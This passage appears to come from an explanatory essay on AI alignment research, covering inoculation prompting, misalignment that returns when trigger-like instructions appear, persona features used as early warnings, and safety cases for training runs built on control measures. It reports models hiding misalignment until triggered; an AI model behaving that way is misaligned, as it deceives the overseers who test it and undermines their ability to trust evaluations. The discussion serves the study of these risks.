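Developers currently shape the data, test the resulting model and fix the problems they find. One technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data which states that a bad behaviour is allowed, so that the model does not learn the behaviour as a sign of bad character. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used it in the reinforcement learning of its production models. In their own smaller experiments, it removed misalignment on standard questions, but instructions similar in form to the one used in training could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own answers or including reasoning in the data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

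There is a serious case for continuing without a theory. Engineers reached today's capabilities without a theory of generalization, and alignment may succeed without one too. Wang and colleagues' toxic-persona feature sometimes showed that a training run was going wrong before their tests of the model's answers did, and they suggest using such features as an early warning. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the repairs worthwhile because these often reduce misalignment even when the trigger is present. If a deep understanding is out of reach, as some researchers believe, effort may be better spent on safeguards around deployed models and on policy.

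Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of steam engines. Tinkering was enough until engineers pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. After fatal accidents, they needed thermodynamics to run them safely. The comparison supports the need for a theory in the long run, but it also shows that people used a dangerous technology for decades without one. They could do so because a boiler explosion did only local damage, and others could learn from it.

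The choice matters most for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can support a safety case for a finished model by testing that model. A safety case for a training run has to be made before the final model exists, so at least one of its premises must be a forecast. Developers can avoid forecasting the model's goals if they can show that their controls would contain it whatever it learned, and they can test those controls directly. But that argument needs an upper limit on the model's future abilities, and forecasts of abilities are least reliable for the individual tasks that matter here. The argument also covers only training, and once people use the model outside those controls, its safety again depends on how it behaves in untested situations.
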